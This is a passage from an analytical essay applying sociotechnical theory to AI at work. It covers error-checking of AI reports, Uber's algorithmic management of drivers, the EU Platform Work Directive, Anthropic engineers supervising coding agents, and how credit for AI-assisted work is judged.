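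The model also leaves out trust. Each attempt has a known chance of success, and people use the AI whenever that saves time. *The Cybernetic Teammate* cites a laboratory study by Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) in which team performance fell even though the AI was better than people at the specific task. Team members trusted each other less and coordinated badly. Using AI to save time on one step can therefore make the whole process worse, for reasons unrelated to how often the AI succeeds.

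If two companies have the same steps, AI, wages and hand-off costs, the model normally gives the same arrangement for both. This makes it a milder version of the technological imperative that Trist attacked. The model would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if such companies organized their work differently for years and did equally well. Sociotechnical theory allows for that result but, unlike the model, cannot predict which steps AI will take over.

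### When a separate specialist is worth the hand-off

The strongest reason to keep jobs separate is that somebody has to notice when the AI is wrong. The model assumes that the person who checks a chain recognizes every failure. In the report example, 36 percent of the AI's attempts contain an error. A person who understands both analysis and writing might miss one faulty report in ten, and about 5 percent of the reports that reach managers would then be wrong. If the company instead gave the merged job to the writer, who can judge the prose but not the statistics, he or she might miss half of the faulty reports. About 22 percent of the reports that reach managers would then be wrong.

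The company might not notice, because the less competent arrangement would look more productive in its figures. A checker who accepts more faulty work sends less of it back, so the writer would spend about 20 minutes on the check instead of 25.

A second check adds little. If an analyst checked the analysis and a writer checked the draft, each missing one error in ten, slightly under 5 percent of the finished reports would be wrong, which is hardly better than with one checker who is equally good at both. The company needs someone who can spot the error, but that has to be a separate specialist only if nobody in the merged job can do it. Engineers who use AI to work outside their specialty face the same problem.

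Professionals may also find AI output harder to check than a colleague's work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* cites a working paper by Randazzo and colleagues (2025) whose title describes professionals getting "persuasion bombed" when they try to validate a language model's output. Someone who argues with an AI about an unfamiliar subject has little to judge the answer by except how convincing it sounds.

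Accountability can also keep people essential in a role even when AI can do many of its tasks, according to OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026). OpenAI's July report cautions that "specialists remain critical for expert-level judgment and review", according to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*. Making the writer responsible for the statistics does little good if the writer can't tell whether they are right.

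If the person in the merged job has the skills, responsible autonomy becomes an argument for merging. An analyst responsible for the numbers and a writer responsible for the words can blame each other for a misleading report, but one person responsible for the whole report can't shift the blame this way. A company could also merge the jobs only for routine reports and send unusual ones to an analyst, much as the composite mining groups left critical jobs to their most experienced members when conditions were bad.

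The company would still need to train new analysts, which raises the same problem as for radiology trainees who see the AI's answer first. It can continue for some years with its current analysts, and the minutes saved per report will not measure the lost practice.

Before merging the jobs, the company could add errors to a sample of reports and see how many the analyst, the writer and a person trained in both find. If the person trained in both does as well as the two specialists together, the merger removes a hand-off at little risk. The company should repeat the test a year later, when that person has spent less time doing analysis and more time approving it.

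## Ride-hailing drivers managed by algorithms

In offices and hospitals, AI changed particular tasks, but human managers still assigned and judged the work. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber have given most of those managerial tasks to software. When a passenger orders a car through the app, the software offers the trip to a driver, sets the price and the driver's pay, records the route and collects the passenger's rating. Lindsey Cameron, a management researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Knowledge at Wharton that she drove part-time for three years without ever speaking to an Uber employee.

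Ride-hailing is a difficult case for the claim that designing the social and technical sides of work together benefits both workers and owners. A platform may do well for its owner even if its drivers lack information, a fair way to appeal decisions and a group to belong to.

### One trip through the app

*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) is a nine-month study of Uber's American drivers that began in December 2014. The researchers collected about 1,350 items, mainly from five online forums where drivers compared experiences, and interviewed seven drivers at length. People who post on such forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than other drivers, so the study is better evidence of how the app worked and how drivers responded than of how common each complaint was. Uber has changed many of its rules since then.

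| Step | Managerial task | What the driver could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Assigning work | Whether to accept a trip |
| Pricing | Setting pay | When and where to drive |
| Monitoring | Supervising | Whether to keep separate records |
| Rating | Appraising performance | How to treat passengers |
| Deactivation | Suspending and firing | Whether to complain |

When Uber's app offered a trip, the driver had about 15 seconds to accept it and could not see the destination or the fare. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20 percent of the rest, which left the driver with $3.20 or less before fuel. Drivers could turn trips down, but Uber expected them to accept 80 or 90 percent. Hiding the destination had a legitimate use, because it stopped drivers from avoiding certain neighborhoods, but it also meant they could not tell which trips would lose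 them money.

Uber set the basic rates, and drivers' contract allowed them to negotiate a lower fare but not a higher one. Uber also raised fares where demand exceeded supply, which it called surge pricing. The increase depended on the passenger's location, so a driver who went to an area with fares at 3.5 times the normal rate might get a request from a neighboring area at 1.5 times. Sometimes so many drivers arrived that the surge disappeared. "Don't chase the surge" became standard advice to newcomers. Drivers who tried to log off might get a message about high demand.

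The app also recorded each route. One driver in Seattle welcomed this because it discouraged dishonest drivers from taking detours. Another, near Austin, lost about half the pay for a trip when a passenger complained that the route was inefficient. He got the money back by sending Uber dashcam footage of the passenger giving him turn-by-turn directions.

After the trip, the passenger gave the driver one to five stars. Drivers needed an average of about 4.6 over their last 500 rated trips, although some received deactivation notices after low ratings on only 25 or 50. Many passengers did not realize that four stars was below the required average. They also had no separate way to rate the app, so a driver could lose stars for the app's errors.

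Luck affects drivers' ratings more when the rating period is short. If 2 percent of passengers give one star whoever is driving, and the rest give five, the average driver scores 4.92 over 500 trips. But three one-star ratings in a block of 25 trips reduce the average for that block to 4.52. If the 500 trips are divided into 20 blocks of 25, about 23 percent of drivers will fall below 4.6 in at least one block through bad luck alone.

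Drivers who wanted to dispute a rating or a payment wrote to support staff, who often sent standard replies. Some drivers called the staff "Uber's robots". Rosenblat and Stark note that no one acted as a "foreman" who could settle drivers' problems with the company. Miners on a conventional coal face in Durham, by contrast, had a deputy they could argue with.

Uber's drivers were accountable for the whole trip, as workers with responsible autonomy are, but they had little of the authority such workers have. They had to answer even for things they could not see in advance or change.

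### Control without a supervisor

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, review research on how employers use algorithms to control workers. They start from three things that any employer does to get the work it wants, and identify two ways in which algorithms can do each:

| Purpose | Methods | Example from ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Restricting, recommending | Hiding the destination, sending messages about demand |
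| Evaluation | Recording, rating | Tracking the route, averaging passengers' stars |
| Discipline | Replacing, rewarding | Deactivating drivers, offering guaranteed hourly pay |

A reward such as the hourly guarantee can bring back the fixed shifts that drivers supposedly escaped. To qualify, a driver typically had to accept 90 percent of requests, be online for at least 50 minutes of every hour, complete a trip each hour and keep a high rating.

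Employers controlled work long before they had algorithms, using assembly lines to set the pace and rulebooks to set out duties and penalties. Kellogg and colleagues explain that algorithms can cover more of what workers do, respond instantly, adjust to each worker's behavior, and be harder to understand than these earlier methods. Ride-hailing companies could see drivers' work from the start, while British coal managers gained a similar view only when data from the coal face reached a control room.

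Kellogg and colleagues argue that most management research has emphasized the economic value of algorithms and missed the struggle over control. In their view, managers introduce technology to get more value from people's labor, and workers resist to protect their autonomy. This is also an objection to sociotechnical theory, because even if a designer treats a bad job as a mistake and looks for a better arrangement, an owner who profits from the bad job has no reason to change it.

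### Why many drivers like the work

In *The Making of the Good Bad Job*, a seven-year qualitative study of ride-hailing, Cameron (2024) reports that many drivers do not feel controlled. Many said they liked the work and found choice in it. In an earlier version of the study, *(Relative) Freedom in Algorithms*, Cameron explains that the software divides the work into many separate encounters with the algorithm, which gives drivers more frequent choices.

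Some drivers used what Cameron calls engagement tactics, generally following the app's suggestions. Others used "deviance tactics", such as declining several trips in a row in the hope of raising surge prices. Both groups came to see themselves as skilled at the job. Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling*, an interview with Cameron, explains that these choices also help the company, because drivers who are busy trying to beat the system stay online.

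Cameron describes ride-hailing as a "good bad job", in which real but narrow choices can hide deeper problems. The idea draws on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who studied how factory workers in the 1970s came to cooperate willingly with management. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) disputes that AI generally produces this kind of consent, and instead emphasizes closer surveillance and decisions that workers cannot understand.

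The two accounts can be reconciled. A driver can make 50 choices a day about where to wait and which trips to accept, and still have no say in what a trip pays. Drivers who dislike the work may also leave before researchers interview them. Just over half of the people who started driving for Uber in the United States in 2013 were still active a little over a year later. Interviews with current drivers can show why people stay, but they will tend to overstate how much recruits as a whole like the job.

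### What dynamic pricing did to pay

Whether drivers share in the platform's gains depends mostly on pay. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers obtained their records from Uber under data protection law, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers.

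Uber originally based British fares on time and distance and kept a fixed share, first 20 percent and later 25. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately, depending on the place, time, chance of cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. In the following year, Uber's median share rose, and on some trips it reached 50 percent. Passengers paid more, but most drivers earned less per hour, and a small number earned more. Drivers also waited longer for trips and could no longer predict their pay from similar past trips.

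The records come from Uber's own systems, so they do not depend on drivers' memories. But the drivers volunteered through an organization that campaigns on their behalf, and may not be typical. The study also compares the same market before and after the pricing change, with no group of drivers who kept the old pricing, so it cannot rule out other causes, such as a rise in the number of drivers. An Uber spokesman had told reporters that the company's share was stable when averaged over a week, but drivers could not check this trip by trip because the app did not show them what passengers paid.

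The definition of working time matters as much as the rate of pay. In 2021, Britain's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available. Uber still pays them only for driving to pick up passengers and carrying them. Binns and colleagues point out that Uber can therefore shorten passengers' waits by having more drivers online, without paying the drivers for the extra time they spend waiting.

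An invented example shows how this divides the gains. A trip takes 18 minutes, including the drive to the passenger, and pays the driver £8 and the platform £3. Passengers order slightly more trips when more drivers are nearby.

| | 100 drivers online | 125 drivers online |
|---|---|---|
| Trips per hour in the whole city | 200 | 210 |
| Minutes of paid work per driver per hour | 36 | 30 |
| Driver's pay per paid hour | £26.67 | £26.67 |
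| Driver's pay per hour online | £16.00 | £13.44 |
| Platform's income per hour | £600 | £630 |

The platform gains 5 percent and each driver loses 16 percent, although pay per paid hour has not changed. Passengers also benefit. A platform that measures its performance by waiting times and its own income would count this as an improvement.

### Poor design, or good design for the owner

A sociotechnical theorist could reply that the platform is ignoring problems that will eventually hurt it too. Drivers leave, they game the system, and they dispute decisions that a competent supervisor would never have made. On this view, designing the software and the drivers' role together would be better for everyone.

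Turnover data offer limited support for this. Uber lost almost half of its 2013 recruits within just over a year, but its American drivers increased from 160,000 in 2014 to 400,000 in 2015. Some people also want only a temporary side job, so poor design doesn't explain every departure.

The earlier example shows how expensive turnover would have to be to change the platform's decision. If the city is this busy for 100 hours a week, the additional drivers bring the platform £3,000 a week. If each driver works 25 hours a week, the platform needs 500 drivers to keep 125 online. If replacing a driver costs £300, turnover cancels the gain only when 10 more drivers leave each week than otherwise would, which adds up to more than the entire workforce in a year. If a replacement costs £3,000, one additional departure a week is enough. Whether turnover would change the platform's decision therefore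 depends on the cost of replacing a driver, which the field studies do not report.

Drivers who game the algorithm by declining trips to raise the surge price make passengers wait, but Cameron found that gaming also keeps drivers willing to work. A design that prevented gaming might reduce that willingness.

Disputes are stronger evidence of bad design. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a survey of platform workers in Texas by Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organization. Nearly a third reported that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of these, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. These mistakes may still cost the platform little, because another driver is usually available for the next trip.

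In Durham, bad jobs cost the owner money through absence, delays and extra workers, but a ride-hailing platform can pass much of the equivalent cost on to drivers as unpaid waiting. This suggests that owners gain from improving jobs when they bear the cost of bad ones, a condition the joint-design claim usually leaves out. A defender of the claim could count drivers' losses as part of the platform's performance, but then a design that harms drivers would be poor by definition, and the claim would no longer predict what owners gain.

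There may well be better ways to manage drivers. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Cameron recommends keeping a person involved in decisions, avoiding rigid performance limits and letting workers appeal. Binns and colleagues cite a study of the delivery app Wolt, whose couriers found its algorithmic management less harsh than Uber's. This supports the claim that companies can organize work differently around similar technology, but it does not show that the less harsh approach is more profitable. To find out, a platform could introduce human appeals in randomly chosen cities and compare turnover, waiting times and profit with those in other cities.

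In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had automatically deactivated drivers between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The software deactivated drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently for persistently low ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. "Drivers were deactivated without warning," the authority's deputy chair told reporters, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine. If the fine stands, it will show that outsiders can make poor treatment of drivers expensive, but not that the treatment was bad for business in itself.

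### Changing drivers' role by law

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) is meant to change the social subsystem directly by giving drivers and couriers rights that platforms had not offered them. EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law.

Under the Platform Work Directive's best-known rule, the law presumes that a person is an employee when the facts indicate that a platform controls and directs their work, and the platform has to prove otherwise, as Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status* explains. Employees have a right to the minimum wage and sick pay. Depending on how a country defines working time, employment could also require platforms to pay for waiting time that is now unpaid.

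Other rules deal with the software:

| Problem for drivers | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| They do not know how the software judges them | Platforms must tell workers about automated monitoring and decisions |
| Software suspends them | Only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker |
| They cannot get a decision corrected | Workers can obtain human review and contest decisions |
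| Platforms change the system without asking them | Platforms must consult workers' representatives first |
| They have no workplace in which to meet | Platforms must provide a private channel for workers to communicate |

The last two rules come closest to joint design because they bring workers into decisions about the technology and help them form a group. Platforms have penalized collective action before. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system gave couriers less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike.

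The requirement for a human decision could have little effect. A reviewer who sees only what the software flagged and has a minute for each case will probably approve most suspensions. Regulators should check how often reviewers overturn the software's suspensions and how long drivers wait without income. Data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions, so the Dutch authority could fine Uber for conduct that ended years before the deadline.

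Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met that deadline. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reports this count from the news site EUobserver. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labor laws, as Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*.

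Employment status may not be enough if the employer does not control the software. A delivery platform can have a subcontractor employ its couriers while still directing them through its app. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, has suggested requiring platforms to employ food couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, agree that banning subcontracted labor would help.

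The delays allow a test of the theory, because the same companies will operate under the new rules in some countries before others. Researchers could track drivers' hourly pay, wrongful suspensions and turnover alongside passengers' waiting times and the platforms' profits. If joint design benefits both sides, drivers' jobs should improve in the early countries without harming the platforms' results. If profits fall as drivers' pay rises, the old arrangement was working well for the platforms' owners. Four countries are a small sample, and Italian courts had already acted against delivery platforms, so the comparison should follow each country from before its law took effect.

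## AI agents in software work at Anthropic

Uber uses software to manage its drivers, but engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, increasingly manage AI agents. They hand the agents coding tasks, answer their questions and decide whether the results are good enough to use. In Anthropic's August 2025 study of its own staff, engineers still worked alongside Claude on most tasks. By its second study, in 2026, the agents were producing more than anyone could read.

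### Coding assistants before agents

Earlier coding tools worked much like the assistant for customer support workers. They suggested a few lines of code, and the programmer accepted or rejected them. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) studied how one such tool, GitHub Copilot, changed the work of open-source maintainers, who write code for public projects but also review other people's contributions and sort through problem reports. GitHub, which hosts these projects, gave Copilot free to the top maintainers. The study compared those just above the cutoff with those just below it, who should otherwise have been very similar.

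With Copilot, coding rose by about 12 percent as a share of maintainers' activity, and project management fell by about 25 percent. Maintainers also worked more on their own. The consequences for a project depend heavily on whether other people took over the management, there was less to manage, or the work went undone.

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial to test whether AI makes software developers faster. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI on. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

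In February 2026, METR described a follow-up in which developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, although the plausible range ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. METR considered this result unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the trial, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so the trial probably understated the benefit.

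### What staff delegated in August 2025

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 records of coding sessions from February and August of that year. Staff said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier, and that it raised their productivity by 50 percent.

METR's first trial is a good reason to doubt the 50 percent that staff reported, and so is the fact that they did not answer anonymously. However, when the engineering department adopted Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the number of code changes that each engineer completed per day rose by 67 percent. Anthropic's staff said they kept for themselves the kind of tasks that had gone badly in METR's trial, which were in large, familiar projects with a lot of unwritten knowledge.

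Staff estimated that they would not have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work without it. This comes to about 16 percent of all their work. If output rose from 100 to 150 units, as they believed, about 24 of the extra 50 units were work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as small repairs and dashboards. Some of this work was surely useful, but a company that counts all of it at full value will overestimate its gains.

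More than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of their work. They gave Claude tasks that were boring or easy to check, and kept design decisions for themselves. This division of work was already changing, as Claude Code went from about 10 actions in a row without human input in February to about 21 in August.

Engineers also worked outside their specialties, as ChatGPT users do. One who normally worked on servers built an interface that surprised the designers. This can be risky. A security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and that only someone with experience would have recognized the danger.

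One employee took 80 to 90 percent of their questions to Claude instead of to colleagues. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked for help less often, though they got better answers and learned faster. This matches the prediction in the pharmacy example that junior assistants would ask for help less often when an AI tool could answer their questions about drugs. The evidence is mixed, since about half of the interviewees said they worked with colleagues as much as before.

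### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, employee-directed agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, this figure excludes agents running without anyone directing them. With those included, agents' hours had overtaken employees' in March.

The ratio is a better measure of how much software was running than of how much work it did. Each employee counts for 40 hours a week, while an agent's hours include those of any helper agents it starts, according to 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. If an agent and five helpers run for an hour, the company records six hours, even if a person could have done the job in 20 minutes.

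| | Change |
|---|---|
| Meta-work, as a share of interactive Claude sessions | from 10% to 22% |
| Time the median employee spends in meetings | up 20% in a year |
| Monthly chance of changing departments, for staff with at least a year's service | up 50% from 2025 to 2026 |
| Junior share of technical hires | from 27% to 9% |
| Junior share of technical staff | from 21% to 14% |
| Technical share of all staff | from 61% to 56% |

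Meta-work is work on the agents instead of on the task itself. It includes writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning for other agents or reviewing their output, and building dashboards to monitor them. A classifier estimated its share from 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. The resulting figure of 22 percent covers only employees' sessions with Claude, although Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, describes it as a share of their time. Someone who spends a quarter of the day in such sessions would spend 5 or 6 percent of the day on meta-work. Even so, this is the clearest support so far for Herrmann's prediction that AI creates new sub-tasks for people.

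Some employees lost their old tasks altogether. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a team that wrote short texts for Anthropic's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page. In spring 2026 the team started using AI to write them, then moved on to writing instructions and tests for Claude. Anthropic says it tries to identify jobs at risk and find new positions for the people in them. The company was also growing fast, which creates vacancies, so AI does not explain every transfer.

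The 20 percent rise in meeting time calls for the same caution. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that it rose because engineers now do more strategic work, which requires more discussion. In the Copilot trial, however, an AI assistant did not change meeting time. Anthropic also tripled in size in a year, and a larger company has more people to coordinate. Part of the rise comes from hiring more people in non-technical roles. Among technical staff who manage nobody, meeting time rose by 16 percent, but the company's growth may have contributed to that too.

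Agents also changed a social norm. Employees came to see private work, in direct messages and unrecorded meetings, as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged", probably because agents can use only what somebody has written down.

The volume of code then forced Anthropic to replace some of its tools. Neely (2026), in *When agents scale, human-sized systems break first (Anthropic)*, reports that the number of code changes the company accepted rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. Git, the program that most software teams use to track changes, could not handle that volume, and a team of seven spent five months moving the company's code to a new system. People's use of agents, which had already changed their roles, thus changed the technical subsystem as well.

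### When attention runs out

If Anthropic has 3,500 employees and 56 percent of them are technical, 30,000 changes a day is about 15 for each technical employee. Reading each change for 10 minutes would take two and a half hours a day. The changes are only part of what agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the study's estimates of how long an employee would need to read a week's output from their own agents: 12 hours in marketing, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

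Somebody has to decide what to accept and what the agents should do next, but nobody needs to read every word of the agents' output, since much of it consists of intermediate steps. For 80 percent of session time, agents were waiting for a person.

Suppose, for example, that each agent works for 20 minutes, then needs 10 minutes from an engineer, who reads the result, decides whether to accept it and sets the next task. The engineer can review at most six results an hour, however many agents there are.

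| Agents | Results reviewed per hour | Engineer's time used | Agents' time spent working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 6 | 100% | 67% |
| 6 | 6 | 100% | 33% |
| 10 | 6 | 100% | 20% |

Three agents that each take 20 minutes to finish a task keep an engineer fully busy reviewing six results an hour. The engineer would still review six an hour with ten agents, which would spend 80 percent of their time waiting or under review, or with three agents that finished in 10 minutes. The number of reviewed results rises only if each one takes less of the engineer's time.

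Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, because an idle agent costs far less than an idle engineer. Interruptions are a more serious problem. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial and urgent problems in the same tone, like children who treat an unopened juice box as being as urgent as a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to older research on automation, which held that a machine needs some model of what its human partners are doing to be a good team member.

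Anthropic's engineers have responded by building tools to supervise the agents. One agent sorts the requests that other agents send, and some agents review other agents' output. In the example, suppose a sorting agent picks out a third of the results for a full 10-minute review and the engineer glances at each of the rest for a minute. The average review time falls to 4 minutes, so an engineer with ten agents can review 15 results an hour.

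The extra speed lets more flaws through. Suppose one result in ten has a serious flaw, a full review misses one flaw in ten, and a glance catches none. Without sorting, a flawed result gets through about every 17 hours. If the sorting agent sends 80 percent of the flawed results to full review, one gets through about every two and a half hours. Output is 2.5 times as high, but undetected flaws are seven times as frequent. The engineer's manager would see only the increase in output. The task-chain model also leaves out undetected flaws, because it assumes a perfect checker.

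Some evidence on code quality at Anthropic is reassuring. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that the same person had written by hand and with an agent, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, people were no more likely to delete the agents' code within 90 days or to reverse the changes than they were with handwritten code. The comparison is careful, but people reverse a change only after they notice a problem, so the measure will miss more flaws as they read less of the code.

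### Fewer juniors among new engineers

Companies traditionally gave junior engineers well-defined tasks, which are also the easiest to give to an agent. Hochstein reports that Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and the ability to work alone, and less on specialized expertise. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026).

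Juniors' share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, but the number of juniors hired may not have fallen. If Anthropic hired three times as many technical staff as before, it would have hired just as many juniors. It probably employs more junior technical staff than it used to. With the shares in the table, a company that grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people would go from 128 junior technical staff to 235.

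AI is a likely cause of the fall in the junior share of technical hires. In non-technical departments, where agents do less of the work, juniors remained at about a quarter of hires. This makes it unlikely that the company simply lost interest in inexperienced people as it grew. But Anthropic could also have attracted more senior engineers as it became better known, which would have reduced the junior share only in technical departments.

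Evidence from other employers is similar. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 16 percent relative to that of less exposed workers, while the employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does tasks instead of helping people do them, and they remained even with technology companies excluded.

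In July 2026, however, Peter McCrory, a co-author of the Anthropic study, wrote that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", according to Fortune (2026). Both findings can be true, because young people in a few occupations are too small a group to move the national unemployment rate. In interviews, Anthropic's customers also reported reduced hiring and few layoffs, which harms people who do not yet have a job.

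The long-term problem is how people will acquire the judgment that managers now want. One engineer in the 2025 study said people usually learn by solving an easy version of a problem and then struggling with a harder one, and worried that Claude could remove the first step. Another used AI mainly where they had already learned "the hard way" what a correct answer looked like. The study calls this the "paradox of supervision," because people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by relying on it. Some engineers occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay in practice.

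Novices in customer support gained the most from AI, so AI does not inevitably reduce learning. But those novices still answered customers themselves, while an engineer who hands a whole task to an agent sees only the result. A company could test whether this difference matters by having some junior engineers write their own code before they see the agent's, much as a hospital could do with radiology trainees.

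No single company has much reason to train junior engineers. Training is expensive, the engineer may leave for a competitor, and a well-known company can hire people whom others have trained. Hiring them stops working once most companies rely on it. Hochstein expects a shortage of senior engineers if the industry stops hiring juniors. That is plausible, but it assumes that companies will need as many senior engineers as they do today. A shortage would take years to appear, and by then agents might need less supervision than people can imagine now, or a different kind.

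Anthropic gives employees stock, tracks jobs at risk and moves people into new roles. According to the study, "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires", since protecting current staff doesn't help people the company never hired.

### An AI company as its own subject

Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing the study shortly before an expected stock market listing. A company that sells agents benefits if people believe its agents are too productive for humans to keep up with. This is a reason to be more skeptical about the output figures than about the fall in junior hiring, which is unlikely to help the company's image. Anthropic has not released the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check either finding.

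The study does have a comparison group for output. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had started to use agents with 74 who had not, adjusting for each person's earlier output and for company-wide changes each month. The first group produced considerably more code after they started. However, engineers chose when to start, and some may have done so at the beginning of a large project, when their output would have risen anyway. Wilmers and colleagues also note that more code "does not necessarily mean better code or business impact".

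There is no similar company without agents with which to compare the changes in roles, meetings and transfers. The two studies also cannot be combined into a single trend, because the first relied mostly on volunteers' self-reports and the second mostly on company records. The second also did not repeat the question about how much work people could fully delegate, so nobody knows whether the answer is still 0 to 20 percent.

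Wilmers and colleagues think Anthropic could be a "leading indicator" for the rest of the economy. It may be one for software companies, but few employers have staff who built the technology, early access to new models and work that a computer can largely test. A hospital, for example, can't test a treatment plan by running it repeatedly overnight.

### Whether an agent can have a role

Anthropic's agents are software and so belong to the technical subsystem, but employees give them performance reviews, assign some to check the work of others, and ask them questions they used to ask colleagues. In the April 2026 survey, 20 percent of answers to an open question about daily work described a shift from doing the work to "managing Claudes".

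One response would be to count agents as part of the social subsystem as well as the technical one. Steven Alter's definition of a work system already allows machines to be participants. This would make it easier to describe hand-offs between agents, or a junior engineer who turns to Claude instead of a mentor. But pay, standing and job satisfaction do not apply to agents, so much of what the theory says about the social subsystem would not fit some of its members. It would also make the interdependence claim even harder to refute, because installing a new version of Claude would by definition change both subsystems at once, leaving no effect of one on the other to predict.

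It seems better to keep agents in the technical subsystem and to consider the tasks, expectations and responsibility in a role separately. An agent can take over tasks, and people can have expectations of it, but responsibility can't move to it in the same way. The composite miners in Durham left the coal face clear for the next shift partly because a late cycle cost all of them money. An agent has no earnings to lose, so rewards of the kind Cherns recommended can't stop it from creating work for others and can only influence the people who direct it.

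One engineer expected to be "taking accountability for the work of 1, 5, or 100 Claudes". Being accountable for one or five is an ordinary manager's responsibility, but with 100 the engineer would be answerable for a great deal of work that nobody had read. That is closer to the position of an Uber driver who loses stars because of the app's mistakes. The engineer's responsible autonomy would be only formal, because they could reject anything an agent produced but would not have time to check most of it.

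This division of roles should create made work if a company judges engineers by the number of changes they complete. Each engineer can then start more agents and leave colleagues to review the results, much as Durham's cuttermen left coal for the fillers. To test this, a software company could have half its teams fully review their own agents' work before passing it on. If the theory is right, those teams will start fewer agents and their colleagues will spend much less time on reviews, while the number of useful changes hardly falls.

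## Who gets credit for work done with AI

An engineer who directs 20 AI agents is responsible for everything they produce, but colleagues may disagree about how much of it to count as the engineer's own achievement. Their view can affect how much credit the engineer gets, how competent they think the engineer is, and how much the company pays, and each of these can change without the others. Suppose a pharmacy assistant uses an AI tool to write a leaflet about antibiotics. The pharmacist might think the AI did most of the work but admire the assistant's skill in using it. Or the pharmacist might give the assistant full credit but refuse to pay a bonus because the leaflet took only ten minutes.

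Duke's nurses got little credit for their phone calls because nobody recorded the calls, and the best customer support workers got no reward when an AI assistant copied their methods. The experiments on recognition cover a more common situation, in which a manager, colleague or customer knows that someone used AI and has to judge them.

### What doctors and restaurant workers expected

Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed eight IT workers, eight restaurant workers and eight doctors between January and April 2024. Each person described their current job, then imagined doing it with an AI system of their choice. Not everyone gave a clear answer on every point.

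| Expected change with AI | IT workers | Restaurant workers | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and recognition at work | 2 lower, 6 still appreciated | 4 lower, 4 no change | 4 lower, 4 still appreciated |
| Social standing | 1 lower, 5 no change | 8 higher | 1 lower, 6 no change, 1 more genuine respect |
| Pay | 3 higher, 1 no change, 1 lower | 1 higher, 5 no cut, 2 possibly lower | 2 no change, 5 lower |

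One doctor said that doctors earn much of their respect by remembering details about a patient that others have missed. If an AI system reminds every doctor of the same details, patients benefit, but no doctor stands out for remembering them. The restaurant workers expected more respect from the public because everyone would know they could work with AI. Half of them also expected less recognition at work, where they would be competing with AI.

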